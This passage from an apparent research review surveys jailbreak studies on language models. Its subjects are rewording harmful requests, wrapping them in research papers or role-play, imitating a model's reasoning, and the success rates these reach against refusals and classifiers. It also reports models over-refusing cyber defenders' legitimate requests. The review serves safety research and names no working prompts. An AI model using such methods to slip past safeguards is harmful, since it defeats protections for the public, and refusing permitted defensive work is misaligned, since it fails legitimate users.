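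Part of the difference seems to come from easier requests rather than better disguises. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had not trained for safety. Its answers were judged harmful for 79% of the reworded requests and 90% of the preselected ones. Such a model rarely refuses, so a disguise has little to evade, and the preselected requests were probably ones where a judge would readily count any on-topic answer as harmful.

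The preselected figure measures how well a rewording that gets past one model works on others, which is useful to an attacker who can practice on a free open model. The 61.6% figure is a better guide to rewording in general, though the trial also raised it, because the system used the small model's refusals to guide later attempts.

Both figures also depend on the judges. Gemini 3 Flash determined which rewordings passed the trial and was also one of the three final judges, so its mistakes could affect both stages. In the paper's example of a success, the printed answer mostly rephrases the request as a statement, although the judge rated its detail as specific and usable.

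### Whether extra domain knowledge helped

Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing technical tailoring in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Their system alternates between two ways of rewriting. One simply tells the rewriting model to make the request less direct, and the other also supplies a summary of related concepts from the field. The researchers ran each way alone and then both together, and measured how often the result succeeded on the small trial model:

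| Maximum rounds | Plain rewriting | With domain summary | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.3% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 18 | 36.6% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 42.2% | 37.9% | 45.1% |

The domain summary alone did slightly worse than plain rewriting at every round limit, and alternating between the two gained at most 3 points over plain rewriting. Allowing more rounds and changing the rewriting model both made a much bigger difference. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-billion-parameter Llama cut the ten-round success rate from 29.0% to 15.7%. A larger model wasn't always better, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached only 13.2%.

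The ablation suggests that supplying more domain knowledge adds little once a capable model is doing the rewriting. It does not show that technical language is useless to an attacker, because the requests already concerned specialist concepts and the rewriting model could draw on its own knowledge of medicine or finance without a summary. If the result holds more widely, an attacker's own expertise may matter less than expected for getting past a refusal, though it might still matter for judging the quality of the answer.

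### What fine-tuning adds

The study's training experiment gives stronger evidence that the field matters. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the Llama-3.1-8B version that had no safety training, each on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. The copies differed in where the requests came from.

| Source of the refusal examples | ASR on direct specialist requests | ASR on reworded specialist requests |
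|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| AdvBench | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Direct specialist requests | not tested | 14.5% |
| Reworded specialist requests | 20.5% | not tested |

In the model without safety training, rewording requests lowered the harmfulness of the answers by only 2 points. This suggests that rewording removed little of the requests' harmful content, so the gain in other models seems to come mainly from avoiding refusals.

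Training on AdvBench opened a 25-point gap in success rate between direct and reworded requests. The model had learned to refuse direct specialist requests, but this carried over only partly to reworded ones. When the refusal examples were instead direct requests from the specialist fields, the success rate of reworded requests fell to 14.5%, less than half the rate after AdvBench training. Neither training set contained reworded requests, so the improvement apparently came from covering the right subjects, which fits the idea of mismatched generalisation.

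This result could overstate how much the specialist examples help. The reworded requests derive from the direct ones, so some test requests may have been disguised versions of requests the model had already learned to refuse. A fairer test would train on some concepts within a field and test on others.

Training on reworded requests reduced the success rate of the hardest set, the preselected rewordings, to 12.0%, compared with 25.0% after training on direct specialist requests and 55.5% after training on AdvBench. But blunt general requests from HarmfulQA succeeded a little more often after training on reworded requests (15.5%) than after training on direct specialist ones (9.0%). All the fine-tuned copies scored about 6 or 7 points below the starting model's 49.75 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the copies had begun to refuse legitimate professional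 questions.

### General requests reworded without technical language

Specialist content may contribute little to a jailbreak's success if rewording general requests works just as well. In *Rewrite to Jailbreak*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reword general harmful requests more subtly, without adding a story or strings of odd characters. On AdvBench, this raised the ASR from 0.38% to 86.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.38% to 75.4% for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Rewriters trained against those two older models also worked on GPT-4o, raising the ASR from 7.1% to about 85% with an average of 11 or 12 queries per request.

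These gains are larger than the ones StealthGraph achieved with specialist requests, but Huang and colleagues measured success much more leniently. They looked for set phrases in the answers, a method that can badly overstate an attack's success, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests. However, they required each rewording to have a minimum similarity to its original, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the harmfulness of GPT-4o's answers above 4 on average on a five-point scale, so the answers probably didn't just agree to help without providing anything harmful.

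A more serious concern is that requests can lose their original intent. One of the paper's examples softens a request about disinformation so much that it could pass for a question about writing fiction.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on the general requests in AdvBench, which cut its average attack success rate on three other general test sets from 60.2% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on a reworded version of AdvBench cut it further, to 12.1%. Varied wording in refusal training therefore seems to help outside specialist fields too.

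### Rewording in the style of the humanities

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and much larger test, using styles unrelated to technical work. They rewrote harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, in five styles and added a task of interpretation or analysis to each rewritten request. They tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

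The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% for stream of consciousness to 64.7% for an imitation of medieval theology. Golchin and Wetter's rewording of AdvBench produced a similar increase.

Theological prose probably doesn't make the user look like a chemist or a security engineer, so a model that answers a harmful request written that way has presumably failed to connect the unfamiliar form with the harm it was trained to refuse. If so, technical language may work partly because it is also unfamiliar, and any professional credibility it carries would add to that effect. But scholarly prose might make the user look like a literature student, who also seems harmless, so the result doesn't rule out that models' responses depend on who appears to be asking.

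The humanities results also differ from plain rewording in ways that probably increased the success rate. The added analytical task gives the model a second objective that favors complying, a case of competing objectives. One of the five styles is bureaucratic, which is fairly close to professional language. The judge models saw only the answer and had instructions to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. A long interpretation of a strange text is harder to classify than a flat refusal, so this rule would tend to inflate the rates for the rewritten requests more than for the originals.

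Within the benchmark, style mattered much more than subject, at least on average. The gap between the strongest and weakest styles was 28 points, while the three broad risk categories all fell between 54.7% and 57.5%. This comparison is of limited use because only the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category, which draws on requests about indiscriminate weapons, resembles a specialist technical field. The category called cyber offence covers privacy and intellectual-property violations, not hacking.

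The averages for that category conceal large differences between models:

| Model | CBRN requests | Harmful manipulation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.9% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with none of the rewritten weapons requests but did comply with some on other subjects. Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Scout complied more readily with weapons requests than with the rest. A model's safeguards can therefore be strongest or weakest in a specialist field. Claude's result also shows that unfamiliar wording can fail on one subject even when it is fairly effective against the same model on others.

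### Combining the four cells

No study covers the whole two-by-two design. The table below shows which cells each one fills, leaving out StealthGraph's preselected rewordings.

| Study and models | General, direct | General, reworded | Specialist, direct | Specialist, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahréus and colleagues, ChatGPT | – | 52.5% | – | 65.4% |
| Wahréus and colleagues, Gemini | – | 50.0% | – | 88.4% |
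| Wahréus and colleagues, Claude | – | 0.96% | – | 17.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, six models | 5.2–23.9% | – | 15.2% | 61.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, three stronger models | 2.8–10.7% | – | 5.0% | 17.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 7.1% | about 85% | – | – |
| Galisai and colleagues, 31 models | 3.8% | about 55% | – | – |

The general rows are only approximately general, since AILuminate includes weapons requests and questions calling for medical, legal or financial advice. *Knowledge-to-Jailbreak* (Tu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also belongs in the last column. It generated attacks from passages of domain knowledge and built a dataset of 12,974 examples. According to Zheng and colleagues, its aim was to make attacks succeed as often as possible, which is a different goal from comparing fields or forms.

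Rewording added 46 points to specialist requests in StealthGraph and about 51 points to mostly general ones in the humanities benchmark. This difference of about 5 points is not reliable evidence of a negative interaction between rewording and specialist content, because the studies used different models, judges and kinds of rewording, any of which could easily shift the result by more than that. At most, these results show that large gains from rewording don't depend on specialist content.

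Zheng and colleagues offer a rough substitute for the missing general cell. They tested their three stronger models on existing collections of jailbreak prompts, most of them general. The most successful collection, WildJailbreak, had an average ASR of 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for reworded specialist requests. This is mild evidence that specialist rewordings work better. However, the collections were already public, and developers may have trained their models to resist them, so the novelty of the rewordings could explain the difference as well as their specialist content could.

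Severity is probably the hardest confound to remove. Results on the general test sets differ by a factor of more than four on the same six models, even though the field doesn't change. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 let through 59.0% of HarmfulQA's requests but only 6.5% of AdvBench's, which suggests that many HarmfulQA requests look milder. If a set of specialist requests is milder than the general set it is compared with, the field will seem to weaken refusals even if it has no effect. Experimenters could reduce this problem by having people rate all the requests for severity and comparing only those with similar ratings.

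Weak models can distort the attack success rate, lowering it when they fail to understand a specialist request and raising it when they give a confident but useless answer that a lenient judge accepts. Running the same requests through a model without safety training, as Zheng and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of refusals from the effects of the requests and the judge.

A complete experiment would also have to be fairly large, because the interaction combines the uncertainty of four measured rates. With 200 separate requests in each cell and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the interaction for a single model is about ±14 points. A study of StealthGraph's size could detect a very strong advantage for specialist rewording, but would probably miss a moderate one unless it used the same underlying requests in both columns.

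## Experiments on professional context

Some experiments keep a harmful request fixed and change only the material around it, such as the papers a user shares or the earlier turns of a conversation. These test the effect of professional context more directly than comparisons of wording do. But several of them used contexts that would suit almost any harmful request, so they show more about professional context in general than about context tailored to one field.

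### Research papers matched to harmful topics

Hung and colleagues took eight harmful requests on different topics, including chemical weapons, software exploits, fraud and virus synthesis, and found a real research paper related to each. They showed a model the abstract of one paper, discussed it briefly and then made a harmful request from either the same field or a different one. They tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each answer from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for full compliance, and the researchers averaged the scores over three runs.

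Models generally complied more with requests that followed a paper from the same field, an effect Hung and colleagues call vertical unlocking. After a virology abstract, for example, the virus-synthesis request scored between 0.78 and 0.96 across the three models. A score of 0.8 or higher counts as full compliance.

The mismatched papers are a useful control because they are as academic as the matched ones and came with the same kind of discussion. Scholarly prose and a polite preamble therefore can't explain the difference, so the subject of the paper must have mattered.

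The evidence is thin, though. With one request per topic, a single unusually easy request could make a whole field look vulnerable, and Hung and colleagues report exceptions to the pattern. They also compare papers only with each other, not with a no-paper baseline, so their results don't show how much any paper weakened refusals. A higher score doesn't always mean fewer refusals either, because a matched paper supplies relevant terms and methods that could make answers more detailed without making the model less likely to refuse.

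### One safety paper for every topic

Hung and colleagues also placed the same paper about jailbreaking before each of the eight requests. Scores were as high as with the matched papers, and sometimes higher. The researchers call this effect general unlocking and attribute it to training data in which safety researchers routinely discuss threats of every kind.

This result limits the case for tailoring. Matched papers did better than papers from the wrong field, but not clearly better than the jailbreaking paper, which is in effect a generic context and takes less effort to use. On these three models, an attacker who wanted help with chemistry would have gained little by looking for the right chemistry paper.

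Matching may still matter, because a paper about jailbreaking is arguably relevant to every harmful request. If relevance weakens refusals, both results have the same cause, and they differ only because safety research is relevant to more topics than chemistry is. Testing safety papers that barely mention harmful requests would help to check this.

The nearest evidence comes from the full attack that Hung and colleagues built on general unlocking. They ran it with nine safety papers, on 20 requests for each of four models. Papers about attacks, papers about defences and broad surveys all worked. Most combinations reached 100% success, so those results can't show whether one kind of paper works better than another. Results for GPT-5.2 varied most, with 85% to 95% success for the attack papers and 95% to 100% for the rest. A difference of ten points is only two requests out of 20, so it may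 be due to chance.

A judge rated the answers as more harmful when the attack supplied more context, from an abstract alone, to an abstract and method section, to a full paper. The attack succeeded at all three lengths by the ordinary measure, so the extra text seems to have made answers fuller rather than reduced refusals.

### Comparison with other attacks

The full attack, called Jargon, combines safety-research material with a multi-turn conversation and automated rewording of the request. Hung and colleagues used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench to compare it with existing attacks. PAIR uses one language model to refine a prompt against another, while X-Teaming uses several models to plan a conversation. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door escalate gradually.

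| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Crescendo | 22% | 23% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 54% | 48% | 24% |
| X-Teaming | 59% | 18% | 22% |
| Jargon | 93% | 100% | 100% |

These models resisted PAIR almost completely, and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all four older attacks at least three-quarters of the time. The Jargon attack succeeded against all three models on nearly every request, though it was allowed many attempts at each. When the researchers allowed only one version of each query per attempt, its success rate fell to 54% on GPT-5.2, slightly below X-Teaming's, but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

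The table compares whole attacks, so it can't show how much of Jargon's lead comes from the professional context. The paper's ablation removes the extra versions of each query but keeps the safety-research material. A fairer test of context would use the same conversation and number of attempts, but with a paper on an unrelated subject.

The comparison provides even less evidence about tailoring the context to the field of the request. Jargon used the same safety paper for every request, and most of JailbreakBench's ten categories, such as harassment and disinformation, aren't technical fields. The results show that a generic professional context can be part of a very successful attack on well-defended models, but not whether a chemist's or a banker's context would work as well.

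Hung and colleagues came closer to a specialist test by attacking two small open medical models, Meditron3-8B and BioMistral-7B. The attack succeeded on all 100 harmful medical requests they sampled for each model. It used a paper presenting a medical safety benchmark as context. That paper belongs to both medicine and safety research, so either field could explain the result. It is also unclear how often the models would have refused these requests without the attack, because there is no rate for the same requests asked directly.

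### When specialist language helps the defender

Hung and colleagues left the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models out of the experiment with matched papers because some specialist papers set off those models' input classifiers, and the researchers received empty responses. These included virology papers related to virus synthesis. The safety-research material did reach the same models in the full attack.

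Technical language can therefore help a defender as well as an attacker. It may make a model more likely to treat the user as a professional, but it also helps a classifier identify the field under discussion. A classifier for biological weapons would probably flag a virology abstract, even one from a genuine paper, whereas a jailbreaking paper contains little biology for it to detect.

Good classifiers may therefore give a developer an advantage against tailored attacks in the fields they cover. The blocking also limits what the matched-paper experiment can show, because vertical unlocking remains untested on the models whose classifiers blocked the papers. The drawback of this protection is that a virologist who pastes in the same abstract would also receive an empty response.

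### Cybersecurity requests in different conversations

Context can also make a model more cautious. Yang and colleagues collected 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public forum for security specialists. Three cybersecurity experts agreed on the selection, which contains 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. The study tested eight models, which answered almost all the benign questions when asked directly.

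The experiment with fabricated histories described earlier, in which the assistant appeared to have accepted or refused the same request, used the 50 ambiguous questions. A second experiment used 75 questions, 25 from each group. It placed each task in a scripted conversation that led up to it in stages and then asked for another version of the result. An answer counted as compliance only if it provided the requested capability without withholding anything important.

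| Model | Ambiguous, direct | After a refusal | After an acceptance | Mixed, direct | Mixed, staged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% | 96% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% | 89% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% | 65% | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% | 61% | 20% |
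| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% | 76% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% | 95% | 92% |

An earlier refusal reduced compliance on every model. An earlier acceptance raised average compliance by 5.75 points over a direct request (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.25), but lowered it sharply on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The increase disappeared in a smaller repeat with five models, where compliance was 93.0% for direct requests and 90.0% after an acceptance. An attacker therefore can't count on an earlier acceptance to help. In the repeat, compliance was still about 16 points higher after an acceptance than after a refusal, compared with 23 points in the main test.

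The staged conversation lowered average compliance from 74.2% to 57.2%, although gradual escalation is supposed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 account for most of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra context may help some models recognize what the requests would achieve together. Of the 105 answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant.

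Compliance with the benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 answers to 180, which would not be expected if the models had only become better at recognising harm. Some models may have begun refusing because of the conversation's form, whatever the task.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 15 more requests in the staged conversation than when asked directly, and Terra with seven more. Their providers' filters could account for all of the increase, because they blocked 19 direct requests to Sol and 10 to Terra before the model could reply, but none in the conversation. Yang and colleagues don't establish why the blocks stopped.

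These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long technical conversations generally make models less likely to refuse. Jargon succeeded on every request to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Yang and colleagues' staged conversation cut the compliance of its successor, Sonnet 4.6, by more than two-thirds. Jargon adapts to each reply, uses safety-research material and covers many kinds of harmful request, whereas Yang and colleagues used fixed scripts around cybersecurity questions. Any of these differences, or the change of model, could have contributed to the contrasting results.

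### Stated authorisation

The simplest form of professional context is a statement that the user has permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused cyber defenders' requests more often when the requests mentioned authorisation or a defensive role (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). Among requests containing security-sensitive terms, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7% respectively.

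Defenders may have been more likely to mention authorisation when their request sounded alarming. To check this, the researchers rephrased refused requests without mentioning authorisation, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The drop is evidence that mentioning authorisation increases refusals, but a model will answer some requests it previously refused by chance. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% also implies that only about 6% of the 2,390 requests mentioned authorisation, so the estimate is based on roughly 140 requests.

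The tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024 and may have learned to discount claims of authorisation because jailbreaks so often contain them. A person can fake a short claim more easily than a discussion that draws on real papers. If models treat the two differently, a professional setting would need substance to weaken refusals, as Hung and colleagues argue. This is a plausible reading of two quite different studies, but no experiment here varies the amount of professional material, from one sentence to a full set of documents, around an identical request on the same models.

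### A map of the gray zone

Hung and colleagues recorded activations at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B to see what Jargon does inside a model, then reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. The opening questions about the safety paper fell among ordinary harmless queries. The disguised harmful requests fell between these and openly harmful requests, in what the researchers call a gray zone, where the model refuses unreliably.

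The attack queries that obtained the most harmful answers were closer to the openly harmful region than the unsuccessful queries were. This may be because a request disguised enough to look entirely harmless to the model can lose its harmful content, in which case the model answers it but gives the attacker nothing useful.

A map like this is only suggestive, because projecting thousands of dimensions onto two distorts distances, and a query's position may correlate with the model's decision without causing it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) illustrates the second problem by showing that information can be present in a network without determining what the network does. The researchers told a model to withhold certain answers, and it never gave any of them, but a simple decoder could still read every one from the model's activations.

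In the attention measurements described earlier, a long discussion did not by itself dilute the model's attention to warning signs. This also fits poorly with Hung and colleagues' suggestion that longer papers lead to more harmful answers partly because the extra text dilutes that attention. Longer papers may instead work by supplying technical detail for the model to build on, which is their other explanation.

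### Editing the refusal signal

Editing a model's activations can show what causes it to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports such experiments on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the model's harm signal tended to change its answer from no to yes, but it usually still answered no when they strengthened its refusal signal. Edits can therefore push a model towards refusing without pushing it towards judging a request harmful.

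The same study found that the harm signal differs between categories of risk, while the refusal signal varies less. This could explain the two kinds of unlocking if a matched chemistry paper weakens recognition of chemical harm in particular and a safety paper weakens the refusal signal that all categories share. Neither study tested this explanation.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed causal evidence on professional settings. The researchers placed harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with their wording unchanged, in four role-play settings, such as threat analysis and a security exercise, and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across the models and test sets, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for the plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% in the role-play settings. For three of the models,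 the researchers also removed a short standard system message in the role-play condition, so the setting may not explain the whole drop.

For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. They subtracted the average activations for the benign requests from those for the harmful ones, which gives a direction that separates the two. Let r be this difference for plain requests and d the difference in the role-play setting. The share of the original signal that survives is roughly:

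ρ = (d · r) / (r · r)

A ρ of 1 means the signal is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means it is gone. For the AdvBench requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but did not refuse in the role-play setting, ρ in the later layers was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer began. The model still distinguished harmful from benign requests as it read them, but little of that distinction remained where it started to reply.

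The signal also weakened, to between 0.26 and 0.30, for requests that the models still refused. A weaker signal therefore makes refusal less likely but still possible. This is consistent with *HARC*, which found that the harm and refusal signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing part of the signal back just before the answer. With the best settings, the models refused every request again. This result is optimistic because the researchers calculated the edit from the same requests they tested it on. In a stricter test on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between words) in Llama-3.1-8B with those recorded when the prompt had no scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, and replacing the outputs of random sets of heads did not have the same effect.

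Writing the start of a model's answer for it is an attack that seems to exploit the same weakness. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* restored a small model's refusal signal during this attack, which raised the refusal rate on new requests from about 0% to 74%. The same procedure produced a refusal rate of 69% on a second small model. Random edits of equal size had almost no effect on either model.

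Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by shifting the activations associated with the scenario, but refusals of benign requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit seems to have made the models more inclined to refuse in general rather than better at judging which requests to refuse.

The researchers also split each role-play prompt into a description of a role and assignment, a scenario, and instructions about the task. On average, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the role to both raised it by only 12.4, though there may have been less room for an increase. More of the effect therefore came from how the prompt framed the work than from the role it described. This weakens the case for explaining the effect purely by professional identity,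 at least for small models.

The experiment shows that a model in a professional setting can recognize a request as harmful and still not refuse it. All four settings are generic, so the experiment does not compare a setting that matches the request with one that doesn't.

### Style and perceived role

A model may also respond to a text's style, regardless of what the text argues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models tell who wrote each part of their input. Chat systems tag each part as, for example, the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers took harmful requests and added text that imitated the target model's reasoning and argued for compliance. The six OpenAI models they tested answered at most 4% of the plain requests. With the imitation added, the success rate was above 80% on the two open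 models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models.

The researchers then rephrased the added text to remove the model's characteristic style but kept the argument, and attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing the argument had far less effect. Attacks succeeded 63% of the time with plausible justifications and 60% with absurd ones. The attack apparently worked because the text resembled the models' own reasoning, whether or not the argument made sense.

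To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues trained probes to detect role tags from a model's activations. The training text was identical under every tag, so the probes could not learn to rely on style. They still gave the imitated reasoning an average probability of 79% of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rephrasing the imitation lowered its average to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest probabilities and 90% in the group with the highest. This comparison pools the original and rephrased versions, so it partly reflects the difference between them.

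A separate experiment partly answers that concern. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to follow commands hidden in a web page. They kept the command the same and varied how the surrounding text described its source. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command scored higher on the probes for similarity to a user's message.

Imitating a model's reasoning is a generic jailbreak, and no tag marks a user as a chemist, so the result supports claims about technical framing only by analogy. If models infer who wrote a text from its style, they might also infer the writer's profession and treat the writer accordingly. A direct test would rewrite a professional document in lay language while keeping its argument and facts, then measure both the attack's success and the profession the model infers.

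### How far small open models can stand in for frontier ones

Experiments on small open models can show that a jailbreak mechanism exists, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often it defeats a commercial product's safeguards.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Success on one model better predicted success on another when the two represented ordinary prompts more similarly. No pair of very similar models showed poor transfer. A small model may therefore be a reasonable substitute in jailbreak tests for a larger one that represents text in much the same way, but outsiders can't measure that similarity for a closed model.

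Developers have access to their own models' activations and can use them to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that do this for harmful cybersecurity requests in Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. This is a particular concern for professional context, since a harmful question may come after many pages of legitimate material.

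Models behave too differently for results from one to be generalised to the rest. The staged conversation that cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 89% to 27% barely affected Qwen3-Next 80B, and imitated reasoning worked far better on OpenAI's open models than on its GPT-5 series. Ye and colleagues attacked frontier models but could train their probes only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

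A deployed service also has components that a small model run locally lacks. Experiments on Qwen3-8B can show how a virology paper changes the model's own response, but on some commercial systems a classifier would block the paper before the model could answer. Editing experiments on small models are therefore most useful for choosing what to test on a frontier model, while the attack success rate has to be measured on the complete system.

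## Safety benchmarks in specialist fields

Large test sets can show how often models help with harmful requests in one field compared with another. Most use requests without professional context, and some also apply generic jailbreaks to them. They are therefore better at finding gaps in safeguards than at showing whether technical framing caused those gaps.

### How researchers built the test sets

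*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from chemistry. It combines about 1,700 substances, mostly from official lists of controlled chemicals, with more than 500 question templates to produce over 30,000 items. Two tasks ask for a yes-or-no judgement about a substance's properties or permitted uses, and a third asks how to make it. Even GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the yes-or-no tasks, so the benchmark measures ignorance as well as willingness to help with harm. For example, a model that has not been jailbroken can still endanger its user by wrongly calling a pesticide harmless.

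*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six sciences. The researchers took hazardous terms from regulations and official classifications, such as fire-safety ratings for chemicals and rules on transporting radioactive material, added technical synonyms, and used GPT-4o-mini to generate varied requests around these terms. They tested 26 models, and GPT-5 judged whether each response broke a detailed safety policy. GPT-5's judgments agreed with human labels 85% of the time.

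Jiang and colleagues call these requests non-adversarial, but they instructed GPT-4o-mini to make them look harmless to a lay reader and harmful to an expert. Many of the requests are therefore implicit, closer to StealthGraph's reworded prompts than to its direct ones. A high rate of harmful responses on SOSBench may be due to this mild wording as much as to the specialist field.

For finance, *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on Chinese court judgments and practice questions for the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. Language models summarised the cases and turned them into requests for help with 11 kinds of financial crime and three kinds of ethical violation. The researchers added 680 requests from older sets, including TRIDENT, whose finance questions they considered too closely tied to the CFA's code of ethics to reflect the variety of real cases.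 Three finance graduate students checked the final set of 1,881 requests, each in English and Chinese. The main test used three generic attacks on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) hand-wrote 320 requests for malware, covering six aims such as stealing information and disrupting online services. They gave these requests directly to 29 models, then used 11 jailbreak methods to produce 3,520 altered versions. Three language models judged whether each answer was a refusal and rated the other answers from 1 to 4 for quality.

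### Differences between fields

SOSBench allows the broadest comparison because every model received the same number of requests in each science and the same judge assessed the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that broke the policy for seven of the 26 models.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
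| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 5.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.8 | 23.8 | 42.6 | 65.2 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 41.0 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
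| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 96.4 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 84.9 |

The paper's conclusion gives 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1, but the six field rates average 84.9%, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

Pharmacology had the highest rate on 24 of the 26 models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers paid it less attention because earlier benchmarks covered it less. This explanation would fit mismatched generalisation.

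Another possible reason is that the pharmacology requests are milder. The chemistry requests involve substances with the highest official hazard rating, whereas the pharmacology sources include a legal schedule of drugs with accepted medical uses and only moderate-to-low potential for abuse. A sensible model would refuse help with an explosive more readily than with a mild sedative. The gap is so large on some models that severity may not explain all of it, but the results can't separate the two explanations.

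In finance, the three attacks succeeded on about 72% of requests about crimes and 57% of those about ethical violations, averaged over the six models and both languages. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because crimes involve concrete steps, which court records and regulators' reports describe at length. But one of the attacks showed the opposite pattern on GPT-5.1, succeeding on 35.3% of requests about crimes and 66.7% of those about ethical violations. That test used only 25 requests per category, though the 31-point difference is too large to be explained by chance alone.

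The gap between crimes and ethical violations also depends on the judge. For one attack on Qwen2.5-32B in English, the gap was 22 points with the main judge and 9 with another widely used judge. The main judge gave full marks only for a complete violation of ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and advice on committing fraud may fit that description more clearly than advice on neglecting a client.

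Li and colleagues found that models' compliance varied widely even within cybersecurity. They scored responses from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (complete malicious code), and models averaged 1.82 on requests about stealing information but only 0.79 on those about disrupting services or spreading malware. The researchers point to training data and uneven filtering, but requests about stealing information might also be harder to recognise as malicious because tools that collect information have many legitimate uses.

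### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be ranked

General-purpose models answered almost none of the finance requests when asked directly, while GPT-4.1 broke the policy on half of SOSBench's science requests. The researchers selected their requests in nearly opposite ways, so these results don't show that finance is better protected than science.

Hou and colleagues weighted their finance set towards requests that models refuse by keeping only those that Qwen2.5-32B consistently refused. They also used Qwen2.5-32B as one of their six target models, which guaranteed a low success rate for direct requests to it. Jiang and colleagues filtered SOSBench in the opposite direction. They tried their requests on three small models and dropped scientific terms for which none of the three ever gave a harmful answer, so the benchmark favours requests that models answer.

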